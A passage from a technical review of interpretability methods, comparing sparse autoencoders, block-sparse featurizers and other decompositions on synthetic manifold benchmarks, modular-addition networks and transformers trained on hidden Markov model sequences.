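The peak is at k = 4, the number of manifolds present, but four manifolds occupy 10.5 dimensions on average. The SAE then has about one active atom per manifold, and capturing a circle takes two. Centring makes capture harder still, because the strengths that survive TopK are in practice positive, so two atoms reach only a wedge of the plane. For a wedge of φ degrees, the best possible R² is 1/4 + φ/360, which is 0.5 for perpendicular atoms and always below 0.75. By the same reasoning, one atom can explain at most half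 the variance of a centred line segment. The best setting in this experiment is therefore a compromise and falls short of capture as Bhalla and colleagues define it.

The sharing of atoms at low k has a simple mathematical cause, which *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves for two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂. Suppose that the SAE may fire only one atom per input, that f₁ occurs alone with probability P₁, and that both directions occur together at equal strength with probability P₁₂. Tilting the first atom from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle φ gives an expected squared error of

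P₁ sin²φ + P₁₂(1 − sin 2φ)

For a small tilt φ, the first term grows in proportion to φ², while the second falls in proportion to φ, so some tilt always reduces the error if the two directions ever occur together. The best angle satisfies tan 2φ = 2P₁₂/P₁. If f₁ occurs alone ten times as often as it occurs with f₂, the best tilt is 5.7 degrees. More training data would not remove the tilt, because the tilted atom is the better solution under the SAE's objective.

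Bhalla and colleagues also tried to regroup the atoms without labels, using the Ising couplings from the previous section. They report that this recovered the manifolds even outside the range of k in which capture was best, and their plots of the decoded groups show all eight shapes. The couplings formed clean groups at k of about 8 to 16, weak groups below that range, and fragmented groups above it. The range includes 10.5, the average number of dimensions that four manifolds occupy, so regrouping seems to work best when the SAE can fire about as many atoms as there are dimensions to represent.

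However, the benchmark does not test the main reason for using an Ising model, which is to discount atoms that fire together only because their concepts occur together. In these data, every pair of manifolds occurs together equally often, so counting how often atoms fire together might have worked as well.

### Block-sparse featurizers and their rivals

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues built a more crowded version of this benchmark, with 128 factors in 128 dimensions. Half the factors were line segments and half came from the other seven shapes, so together they needed about 237 dimensions. Each vector was again the sum of four factors chosen with equal probability, this time without noise. The researchers trained on 300,000 vectors and evaluated on 100,000.

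They matched each factor to the block whose firing best predicted the factor's presence, then decoded that block alone and computed R² against the factor's true contribution. As an upper limit, they used an oracle that is given which factors are present and which subspaces they occupy, and solves for the contributions by least squares. The SAE has no blocks, so they matched each factor to its best-fitting atoms, using as many atoms as the factor has dimensions.

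| Method | What it learns | Mean R² | Mean R² after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Nothing: it receives the true subspaces | 0.99 | – |
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | Blocks of directions | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | Small groups of coordinates called experts | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | Single directions | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Regions, each with its own subspace | 0.38 | 0.88 |

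Gradient descent found the right subspaces here, which the derivation of block sparsity could not guarantee, and a single pass through the encoder could read out the factors. The vanilla version worked best with 256 blocks of four directions each and four blocks active per input. Every vector also has four factors, each needing at most three dimensions, but a researcher working on a language model would not know either number in advance.

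Fel and colleagues gave the SAE a version of TopK that allows negative strengths, so a restriction to positive strengths does not explain its low score. Two signed atoms can capture a centred ring, and twelve are enough for any four of the planted factors. A dictionary that captures everything therefore exists when k is large enough, but no setting they tried averaged above 0.53. That average is hard to interpret because half the factors are line segments. A method that recovered every segment perfectly and nothing of the other shapes would score 0.50.

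The score uses only inputs that contain the factor, so it does not directly penalize a block for firing when the factor is absent. It also depends little on the variety of shapes, because a block selects a flat subspace, and the spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices in this benchmark all occupy three-dimensional ones. The test therefore measures how well a method separates subspaces, and researchers must plot the points inside each block to see the curved shapes.

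Francel proposed SMixAE in 2026. According to Fel and colleagues, its encoder applies a linear map and then a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without removing them. It divides the result among experts and compresses each expert's part to a few coordinates. It then keeps the experts with the largest norms across a whole batch of inputs and decodes them through a shared dictionary. Fel and colleagues raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85 by removing the leaky ReLU and selecting a fixed number of experts for each input separately.

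They did not report how much each change contributed. Selecting a fixed number of experts per input may have helped partly because it suits this benchmark, where every planted vector contains exactly four factors. Selecting across a batch lets some inputs use more experts than others, which could help with text, where one token may involve many more concepts than another.

### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

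The mixture of factor analysers (MFA) is an older statistical model that Shafran and colleagues applied to language models in *From Directions to Regions*. It assumes that each activation comes from one of many regions:

x = μ_c + W_c z + ε, for a single region c chosen at random

Here μ_c is the centre of region c, the columns of W_c are its few directions of variation, z holds normally distributed coordinates, and ε is noise. To fit the model, Shafran and colleagues place the centres with k-means, then adjust all the parameters by gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of the observed activations.

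Given a new activation, the model computes a responsibility R_c for each region, which is the probability that the activation came from that region. It then reconstructs the activation as

x̂ = Σ R_c(μ_c + W_c ẑ_c)

where ẑ_c is the best estimate of the coordinates within region c. The responsibilities always add up to 1, because they express uncertainty about which single region is the right one.

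That constraint causes the failure on sums. Suppose that a vector is the sum of points on four rings in perpendicular planes, and the model has learned one region for each plane. The correct reconstruction would give each region a weight of 1, but the model can at best give each 1/4, which shrinks every ring's contribution to a quarter of its true size. R² for each ring is then 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44, and any other set of weights gives a lower average R². This limit is close to the 0.38 that Fel and colleagues measured for individual factors and the 0.47 they report for whole vectors.

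The model could represent the sums correctly with a separate region for every combination of factors. But there are 10,668,000 ways to choose four factors from 128, and no region would represent a single factor. Two regions would be enough for the two-ring data of Engels and colleagues, where each point lies on only one ring.

Fel and colleagues repaired the MFA without changing the subspaces it had learned. For each input, they selected the subspaces that fit it best and solved for the coordinates in all of them jointly by least squares, sometimes followed by brief further training. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.88, so most of the error came from how the model combines its regions. The repaired procedure no longer follows from the model's assumptions, and Fel and colleagues present it as a heuristic.

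### Groups of mutually exclusive features

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) plants groups of directions instead of curves. At most one direction in a group is active at a time, just as the previous word in a sentence can be "the" or "a" but not both. The vectors come from a small trained network, so their structure is less certain than in the experiments above. The network, which Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, is trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it.

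The first test used 40 features in two groups of 20 and a network with 12 dimensions. Each group was inactive on a quarter of the inputs, and on the rest one randomly chosen member was active. After training, the network stored the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, and the features within each group overlapped.

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), looks for such subspaces using only the compressed vectors. It rotates the space, splits the rotated coordinates into sets, and adjusts the rotation to minimise

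(1/N) Σ (distance from each point to its nearest neighbour within each subspace)

where the sum runs over all N points and all subspaces. If a subspace contains exactly one group, the points projected onto it fall along a few lines, one for each feature, so every point has a close neighbour. If the subspace mixes two groups, the projected points show many combinations of features and are further apart. NDM starts with two-dimensional subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information stays above a threshold, so the researcher does not have to specify their number or size.

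In the first test, NDM found two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group. It was also correct for four groups with 40 features in total. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64 dimensions, the result was close to the planted one, but a few subspaces still mixed groups. Huang and Hahn attribute the mixing to the optimisation, which can get stuck, rather than to the objective. In the two smaller tests, the average neighbour distance fell from 0.011–0.016 to 0.004 once the subspaces stopped mixing groups. To help the optimisation, they scrambled two subspaces every 3,000 steps during the first 60,000, choosing poorly performing ones more often. They also found that comparing each point with only a few others was crucial, but they do not know why.

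The toy-model tests of NDM used only networks in which clearly perpendicular groups had already been seen. Such groups do not always form. When each group was inactive on three quarters of the inputs, the groups overlapped because they seldom occurred together. NDM could not have represented heavy overlap, because its subspaces are perpendicular and their dimensions must add up to exactly the dimension of the whole space. The factors in the benchmark of Fel and colleagues have dimensions that total 237 in a 128-dimensional space.

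### When the generator shares the method's assumptions

Each of these studies generated data suited to the method it tested. This is most serious for the table above, because it ranks competing methods. Fel and colleagues derived block sparsity from the assumption that activations are sums of a few points in small flat subspaces, and then generated vectors in exactly that way. They acknowledge that the experiment tests whether block sparsity suits such data, and they treat the additive model as a hypothesis about real networks. The experiment could still have failed, since training might not have found the subspaces. The two repairs also show that specific departures from block sparsity lower the score on sums. But the ranking is little evidence of how the methods would perform on activations that are not sums of this kind.

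A different generator can favour a different method. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) draws each vector from one of two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. The natural description has two features, one pointing at the centre of each cloud. SAEs with many atoms tend to use far more than two, at any strength of the sparsity penalty and with any amount of data. An MFA with two regions has the right form for these vectors, because each one comes from a single region.

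When Shafran and colleagues compared the methods on language models, the MFA was better than SAEs at locating variables that the model uses and usually better at steering its output, the reverse of their order in the table. The two results are compatible because those tasks do not measure the recovery of factors. A method that scores low on planted sums can therefore still be useful for other tasks.

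Shafran and colleagues could also object to the scoring. They found that a broad concept such as emotion often extends over several neighbouring regions, but Fel and colleagues match each factor to only one. This probably matters little here, since the repaired version scored 0.88 with subspaces that the MFA had already learned. The comparison was also not entirely between rival groups, since Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers, and Fel and colleagues say that Francel had already reported SMixAE's failure on this kind of task.

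Correlated factors would make a harder test. Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both chose the factors in each vector without making any pair more likely than another, but some concepts in text often occur together, as weekdays and times of day do. In the example from *Sparse but Wrong*, the best tilt grows from 5.7 degrees to 32 degrees if f₁ occurs with f₂ as often as it occurs alone. An SAE is a block-sparse featurizer with one direction per block, so larger blocks do not remove the incentive to mix factors when too few blocks may be active. Larger blocks may even add to that incentive, because two rings that usually occur together fit into a single block of four directions, which frees the second block for something else.

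Planting factors that spread over many dimensions would test the assumption that factors lie in small flat subspaces. No planted factor in the benchmark of Fel and colleagues needs more than three dimensions, but their analysis of the image classifier Inception-v1 suggests that real factors can. A block with 16 directions, trained on that classifier, represented the orientation of curves partly as a ring that goes around once as the curve turns through 360 degrees. Further components went around two and three times. The single and double loops need four dimensions and together accounted for 77% of the variation. Adding the triple loop brings the total to 89% in six dimensions. A block of four directions, the size that worked best on the synthetic vectors, would therefore miss almost a quarter of the variation.

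The benchmarks also keep the strength of each factor constant. A planted ring always has the same radius, but a concept in a real network can be present weakly or strongly. In the sphere experiments of Michaud and colleagues, varying the distance from the centre sharply reduced the number of atoms an SAE could use. A ring of varying radius fills part of a disc but stays in the same plane, so varying the radius should affect a block-sparse featurizer less than an SAE. If so, constant strengths may exaggerate the gap between the two methods in the table.

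## Networks trained on modular arithmetic

Hand-built vectors show whether a method can separate shapes that an experimenter has added together, but not whether it works on shapes that a network learns in training, which may be distorted or may differ from those expected. The most studied test case for learned shapes is modular addition, the clock arithmetic introduced earlier, in which the network receives a and b and must output c, their sum modulo n. A common choice is n = 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs, few enough to run a trained network on every one. The network looks up a learned vector for each number (its embedding), processes the pair, and gives each of the n candidate answers a score, called a logit.

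In 2023, researchers published the first detailed account of what these networks do. They have since revised it twice, and each revision changed the shape that a discovery method should return.

### Why a network can add with circles

As described earlier, a network can place the number a on a circle at the angle θa = 2πfa/n and add numbers by adding their angles. The whole number f, called the frequency, counts how often the sequence from 0 to n − 1 winds around the circle. Suppose the network gives candidate c the logit

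cos(θa + θb − θc)

The right answer then gets the highest possible value, 1. If f and n have no common factor, no other candidate reaches it.

A single circle separates the candidates poorly. With n = 59, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong candidate scores 0.994, so a little noise could change the answer. Several circles work better because candidates that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a network with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. If the three circles count equally, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong candidates, which are off by 20, score 1.94.

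*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) estimates how many frequencies a network needs to add modulo n. If the frequencies are random and there are more than about ln n of them (4.1 for n = 59), the correct answer's logit has at least a 50% chance of exceeding every other logit by 15% of the maximum logit. The derivation uses an approximation that is accurate only for small angles, but the number of frequencies in the paper's trained networks grew roughly as the logarithm of n.

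They compare the procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 can only be 10. Each circle similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and the sets for different frequencies overlap only near the right answer.

If f and n have a common factor, some numbers share a position. With n = 12 and f = 3, for example, 0, 4 and 8 fall on the same point, and the ring has only four distinct points. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with n = 66 tended to use frequencies that share a factor with n. A method that reported a few separate clumps in such a network would be describing its geometry correctly.

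### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account. As McCracken and colleagues describe it, they found sine waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights and activations of one-layer transformers, and tested their interpretation by removing components. They concluded that, for each frequency, the network computes a point at the angle of the sum:

(cos(θa + θb), sin(θa + θb))

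All pairs with the same answer map to the same point, so the activations for one frequency form a ring of n points. This solution, later named the Clock, requires multiplication because cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

Zhong and colleagues then fixed the attention at constant weights, so that the network could only add the two embeddings before its ReLU layer. It still learned the task perfectly, and the embeddings still formed circles. They proposed that this network uses the midpoint of the two embeddings:

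½(Ea + Eb) = cos((θa − θb)/2) · (cos((θa + θb)/2), sin((θa + θb)/2))

The direction of the midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, except that a negative first factor turns it round by 180 degrees. To get the full angle, the network has to double it. Absolute values do this approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The resulting logit is

|cos((θa − θb)/2)| · cos(θa + θb − θc)

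Zhong and colleagues called this solution the Pizza, because the midpoints for each answer lie in two opposite slices of the disc. It differs from the Clock in the factor at the front, which is nearly zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle.

The constant-attention network's behaviour fits this formula. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of its embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. A network with ordinary learned attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

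Two scores summarize these differences. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the learned-attention one. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It was 0.99 and 0.33 for the same two networks, respectively. Across many networks trained with intermediate amounts of attention, both scores switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like values when the amount of attention passed a threshold, which was higher for wider networks.

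Many of their networks did not have circular embeddings. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% passed their test for circles, and among those with two to four layers 6 to 12% did. Some of the others had embeddings that formed a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. The test may undercount circles, since it requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure sine wave. If two circles have the same size, PCA cannot tell them apart and can return mixtures of both. Still, a method that finds no ring in a network that adds perfectly may well be correct.

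### Disc or torus

The third account started from individual neurons. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of fully connected layers) with one to four layers. In the first layer, they found that nearly every neuron's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU, has the form

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′)

where the phases φ and φ′ shift the two waves. They call this a simple neuron. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. In later layers of transformers they also needed waves in a + b. They concluded that Clock and Pizza networks follow one abstract procedure, which left open what shape the neurons of one frequency form together.

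Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, derived that shape. They collected all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and treated their pre-activations for each input pair as one point. The addition formula for cosines turns a simple neuron into

cos θa cos φ − sin θa sin φ + cos θb cos φ′ − sin θb sin φ′

If φ = φ′ in every neuron, the terms combine to (cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ. Each neuron is then a weighted sum of the same two quantities,

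(cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb)

so the whole cloud lies in a plane. These coordinates add one point on a unit circle to another, and such sums fill a disc of radius 2. This is the Pizza's midpoint at twice the size.

If φ and φ′ vary independently from neuron to neuron, the terms do not combine, and the neurons depend on all four of cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. One circle represents a and another represents b, so the cloud is a torus in four dimensions. Adding the coordinates of the two circles projects this torus onto the disc.

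A clock face with n = 12 and f = 1 shows what the projection loses. All the pairs in this table have the answer 6:

| Pair | Angles | Point on the disc | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 90°, 90° | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 5) | 30°, 150° | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 6) | 0°, 180° | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (7, 11) | 210°, 330° | (0, −1) | 1 |

The pairs lie along a line through the centre, with (7, 11) on the opposite side from (1, 5). Pairs with different answers also meet at the centre, such as (1, 7), which sums to 8, and (2, 8), which sums to 10. The 144 ordered pairs occupy only 73 points on the disc. On the torus, each pair has its own point at distance √2 from the centre. Pairs with the same answer do not form a cluster on either shape, so a clustering method should not return the twelve answers as clusters.

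The phases also determine how well the network can read off the sum. The calculation is easiest if each neuron squares its pre-activation instead of applying a ReLU, a simplification that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use for their theory. Let each neuron contribute to candidate c with weight cos(θc + φ + φ′). Squaring the two waves produces, among other terms, cos(θa + θb + φ + φ′), which matches that weight when c is the right answer. Averaged over neurons with evenly spread phases, the logit is

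- cos²((θa − θb)/2) · cos(θa + θb − θc) for the disc, where φ = φ′
- ½ cos(θa + θb − θc) for the torus, where φ and φ′ are independent

The disc gives a logit like the Pizza's, which is zero when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The torus gives the Clock's logit at half the size, although no neuron computes the Clock's ring before its activation function. The geometry therefore cannot be determined from the logits alone.

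Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' theorem gives a disc if the phases match exactly and a torus otherwise, but many networks could fall in between. Suppose the two phases in each neuron differ by a gap δ, with gaps equally likely in either direction and the phases otherwise evenly spread. The first two principal components then account for a share of the variance equal to (1 + average of cos δ)/2. This share is 100% when the phases match. When the phases are independent, it is 50%, and four components account for 25% each. A share of 99% corresponds to gaps of about 11 degrees. The cloud is then still a torus, but it is so flat that most methods would return a disc.

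### What PCA and persistent homology returned

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the prediction on four architectures with n = 59. MLP-Add sums the two embeddings before passing them to an MLP, while MLP-Concat concatenates them. The other two are the transformers with constant and with learned attention. For the transformers, the team used the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Pizza and the Clock. They ran PCA on one group of neurons with a common frequency from each architecture.

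In MLP-Add and both transformers, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance. In MLP-Concat, the first four explained about 25% each, as expected for independent phases. The 99% figure is consistent with the Clock, whose ring also lies in a plane, but the plots count against it. The points fill a disc in all three networks, including the one that had been the standard example of a Clock. In 2023, a discovery method that returned this disc would have seemed to fail.

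They then applied persistent homology to networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random initialisations of each model. In the first layer, the Betti numbers mostly matched those of a disc for MLP-Add and the transformers, and those of a torus for MLP-Concat. In later layers, the Betti numbers for MLP-Concat changed directly to those of a circle, while those for the other three models matched either a disc or a circle.

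Some of the reported discs were mistakes. The logits for one frequency should surround a hole, because the answers are cyclic, yet persistent homology often found none. In every case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand, the hole existed but was too small for the method to detect. Under the Pizza formula with n = 59, the factor |cos((θa − θb)/2)| ranges from 0.027 to 1, so the ideal logits would fill a ring whose inner radius is 2.7% of its outer radius. The algorithm fills in a loop around such a small hole almost as soon as it starts joining points, so the loop is easily dismissed as noise. For even n, some pairs of angles are exactly opposite and the hole closes. The researchers caught the error because they knew the answers were cyclic. In an unfamiliar network they would probably have recorded a disc, even though many other shapes have the same Betti numbers.

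For one-layer networks, they also compared phases directly by recording which input pair activates each neuron most. If the phases match, that pair has a = b. They measured the difference between architectures with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. It was between 0.02 and 0.03 for the two transformers, and between 0.17 and 0.21 for either transformer against MLP-Concat. The number of networks in this experiment is unclear. The main text gives 703 across all four architectures, but two appendices give 703 for each, which would total 2,812.

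They conclude from these results that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their theorem alone cannot establish this, because it assumes simple neurons, which cannot form the Clock's ring before the ReLU. The conclusion depends on how well that assumption fits trained networks. It fits well on the whole, but they note that some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention transformer also contain a wave in a + b, which is the Clock's term.

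The two transformers also differ in ways that their first-layer shape does not capture. The discrepancy between them was 0.78 on Zhong and colleagues' gradient symmetricity score and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the first value "very strong" in their table but call the distance small in the text. Neither score always distinguishes the two architectures, but the gradient result is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are nearly the same.

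### How much of the search was blind

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the neurons by frequency. They arranged each neuron's pre-activations in a grid, with a along one side and b along the other, took a Fourier transform of the grid, and assigned the neuron to its strongest frequency. This uses the labels a and b and the knowledge that waves in a and b are the right components to look for. They then applied PCA and persistent homology to a cloud that contained a single planted shape and little else. The test therefore showed that these methods can recognise a shape after someone has isolated it, which is much easier than finding it.

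Isolating each circle matters a great deal for topology. In a network with equal circles at frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the 59 embeddings, taken as points in six dimensions, lie on a single closed curve. Persistent homology, which joins points closer than r, detects a loop from r = 1.46, but a torus between 1.52 and 1.83. Each number's nearest neighbours are those 4, 20 and 24 steps away, and because 4 + 20 = 24, the links between them form triangles that cover a torus exactly. On a single circle of radius 1, by contrast, the correct loop lasts from 0.11 to 1.75.

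Zhong and colleagues' way of isolating circles depended less on knowing the answer in advance. They ran PCA on the embeddings, plotted consecutive pairs of components, and saw a circle in each plane. The constant-attention network had three main circles and three "accompanying" ones, on which numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle lie close together. The accompanying circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these circles formed early in training to correct the Pizza algorithm's errors and later lost most of their influence. PCA can therefore recover real geometry that the network hardly uses.

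Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, ran a test of clustering that did not start from Fourier frequencies. They trained five transformers with n = 113 and proceeded as follows:

1. Run PCA on each layer's activations, drop directions that barely vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Rotate the result to line up with the directions that most affect the next layer, and drop those with no effect.
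3. Measure how strongly each direction influences each direction in the next layer, and build a graph from these strengths.
4. Use the Leiden algorithm, a relative of the Louvain method described earlier, to divide the graph into groups.

They used Fourier terms only afterwards, to label the directions and judge the groups. Ideally, each group would contain one frequency. They report that this worked "sometimes but not reliably". The clearest example was the simplest of the five networks, and they had to tune the group-size setting. The individual directions were about as good as those from PCA. They examined the ten most important directions in each of three layers in every network, 150 in total. A single Fourier term explained more than 90% of the variance in 74 of them, compared with 68 for PCA, and the whole difference came from one network.

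Blind tests of dictionary methods on these networks seem scarce. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) comes closest to one. It applies crosscoders, a variant of the SAE, to a modular addition transformer and adds a penalty that concentrates each neuron's weight on a single learned feature. Once the dominant feature held more than 60% of the weight, reconstruction error rose sharply. This result is consistent with the theory that a ring needs at least two directions, since each neuron carries both a sine and a cosine. But the paper does not test whether the learned features recover a circle, a disc or a torus.

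Scoring an SAE or a block-sparse featurizer against these shapes would be a useful but difficult test. Every input has a position on every circle, so every factor is always present and the method cannot exploit sparsity. The blocks required would also depend on the shape, since a disc needs two directions, while a torus needs either one block of four directions or two blocks of two.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines another measure that depends on the known answer, the Fourier fraction, which is the share of variation in a network's hidden features that depends only on a + b. A simple neuron scores exactly zero before its activation function, whether its group forms a disc or a torus, because its two waves average out over all pairs with the same sum. After squaring, it scores 0.4. The Fourier fraction therefore measures how far the network has progressed in computing the sum,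 and a low value is not evidence that the planted circles are missing.

### Other tasks and architectures

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that waves of a single frequency also appear in two-layer networks that add three numbers with n = 97 or five numbers with n = 23. If the derivation above is extended to these tasks, independent phases would give a torus with one circle for each number, and matching phases would still give a disc. The difference matters more when the network adds more numbers, because with five numbers the torus would span ten dimensions and the disc only two.

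Recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, learn similar representations. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds six to eight important frequencies in every training run. The rank of the main weight matrices, meaning the number of independent directions they use, was always twice the number of frequencies, as expected if each frequency has a circle in its own plane.

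The structure that a discovery method should find is less settled for other groups. A group is a set with an operation that can always be undone, such as addition modulo n or reordering a list. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks generally represent the elements of a group as matrices and multiply them, much as the Clock composes rotations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For addition modulo 12, the numbers 0, 4 and 8 form one coset. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition.

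### Which frequencies a network adopts

Even where circles are certain to appear, the task does not determine their frequencies, so an experimenter has to find them in each trained network before scoring a method on it. The number of frequencies depends on the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number use all of the roughly n/2 frequencies available. The number dropped to a handful when McCracken and colleagues added a learned embedding or a second hidden layer, but they do not know why.

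He and colleagues explain how each neuron comes to have a single frequency. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on all pairs for n = 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. At the start of training, each neuron's weights contain a random mixture of frequencies. Each frequency has a magnitude, a phase in the input weights and a phase in the output weights. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out large and its output phase starts close to twice its input phase. Because the growth compounds, a small early advantage is enough for one frequency to dominate. Their proof covers neurons that square their input, and they found the same pattern in experiments with ReLU. Their network adds the two embeddings before the hidden layer, so φ always equals φ′ and the architecture guarantees a disc.

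The training procedure also affects the result. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares rules for updating the weights on modular addition with n = 31, and finds that one of them makes the network rely on more frequencies. Across all rules and random seeds, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, well above the 0.85 that Zhong and colleagues measured for their Clock. All of these networks are Clocks by their criterion, but the score is consistent with either shape, because a torus also produces logits that do not depend on a − b, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high distance irrelevance in their MLP-Concat networks.

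## Networks trained on sequences from hidden Markov models

With a hidden Markov model, an experimenter can calculate where every point should lie before training begins, whereas researchers studying modular addition had to work out the correct shape from the trained networks.

### Beliefs that move in a triangle

One matrix per token completely describes a hidden Markov model: row i, column j of the matrix T_z is the probability that a process in state i emits token z and goes to state j. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states, written as a row η, are called the belief state. When token z arrives, Bayes' rule changes it to

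η′ = ηT_z / (ηT_z1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The numerator gives, for each state, the probability of seeing z and ending up in that state. The denominator rescales these numbers so that they add up to one.

The standard test case is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own token (A, B or C). *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a version that stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. After each step, it emits its current state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

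An observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The process may then move, so the probability of state 1 falls to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and the other two rise to 0.11375 each. If the next token is B, the update is as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the token | 0.7725 | 0.11375 | 0.11375 |
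| Chance of B in that state | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.075 |
| Product | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Belief after B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

If B had come before A, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 would be swapped, so the belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as their number.

In the triangle of possible beliefs, each corner stands for certainty about one state. The update for token A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one that extends towards the corner for state 1, and the updates for B and C do the same for the other two corners. Every belief except the starting one comes from applying one of these three maps to an earlier belief. The full set of beliefs is therefore a fractal, consisting of three shrunken and distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on.

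Other processes reach only a few points. Shai and colleagues use one as an illustration. It repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and allows only seven beliefs. Three of these beliefs give a 50% chance that the next digit is 0. An observer holds one of the three before seeing any digits. Another follows "10", when the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The third follows "01", when the next digit must be the random one. The three beliefs agree about the next digit but not about the digits after it, so an observer who merged them would predict later digits less accurately.

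### Fitting a map with the true beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences, with no task except to predict the next token. They then ran it on every possible sequence that fitted its window of ten tokens and recorded the residual stream, the activation that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. Each activation a has 64 entries. For each one they also calculated the true belief b and found the matrix W and offset c that minimise

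Σ ‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

over all the sequences. When they applied the fitted map to the activations of the last layer, the predicted fractal appeared.

Flexible fitting does not explain the result. The map has only 195 parameters, while there are 59,049 sequences of ten tokens alone. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the map, it sent every activation close to the centre of the triangle. The error also fell gradually during training, so the network's architecture and starting weights do not explain the fractal.

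However, the regression used the true belief for every activation, so the fitted map is a probe. It shows that a linear map can recover the geometry from the network's activations, but it does not test whether anyone could have found the geometry without knowing the true beliefs.

With Mess3, it is also unclear whether the network represents beliefs about the hidden state or only next-token probabilities. With these settings, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1), and likewise for the other tokens. Any map that recovers the next-token probabilities therefore also recovers the belief fractal. The fit is still not guaranteed, because a transformer's final layer has to supply the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a constant, and taking logarithms bends the triangle.

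For this reason Shai and colleagues also used a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between pairs of beliefs in the network's fitted representation were explained well by the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and poorly by the distances between their next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented differences between beliefs that don't affect the prediction of the next token.

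No single layer of the RRXOR network held this geometry. The regression recovered it only from the concatenated activations of all the layers. Most of the discovery methods in the previous sections take one layer at a time, so they could search every layer of this network and still miss the geometry.

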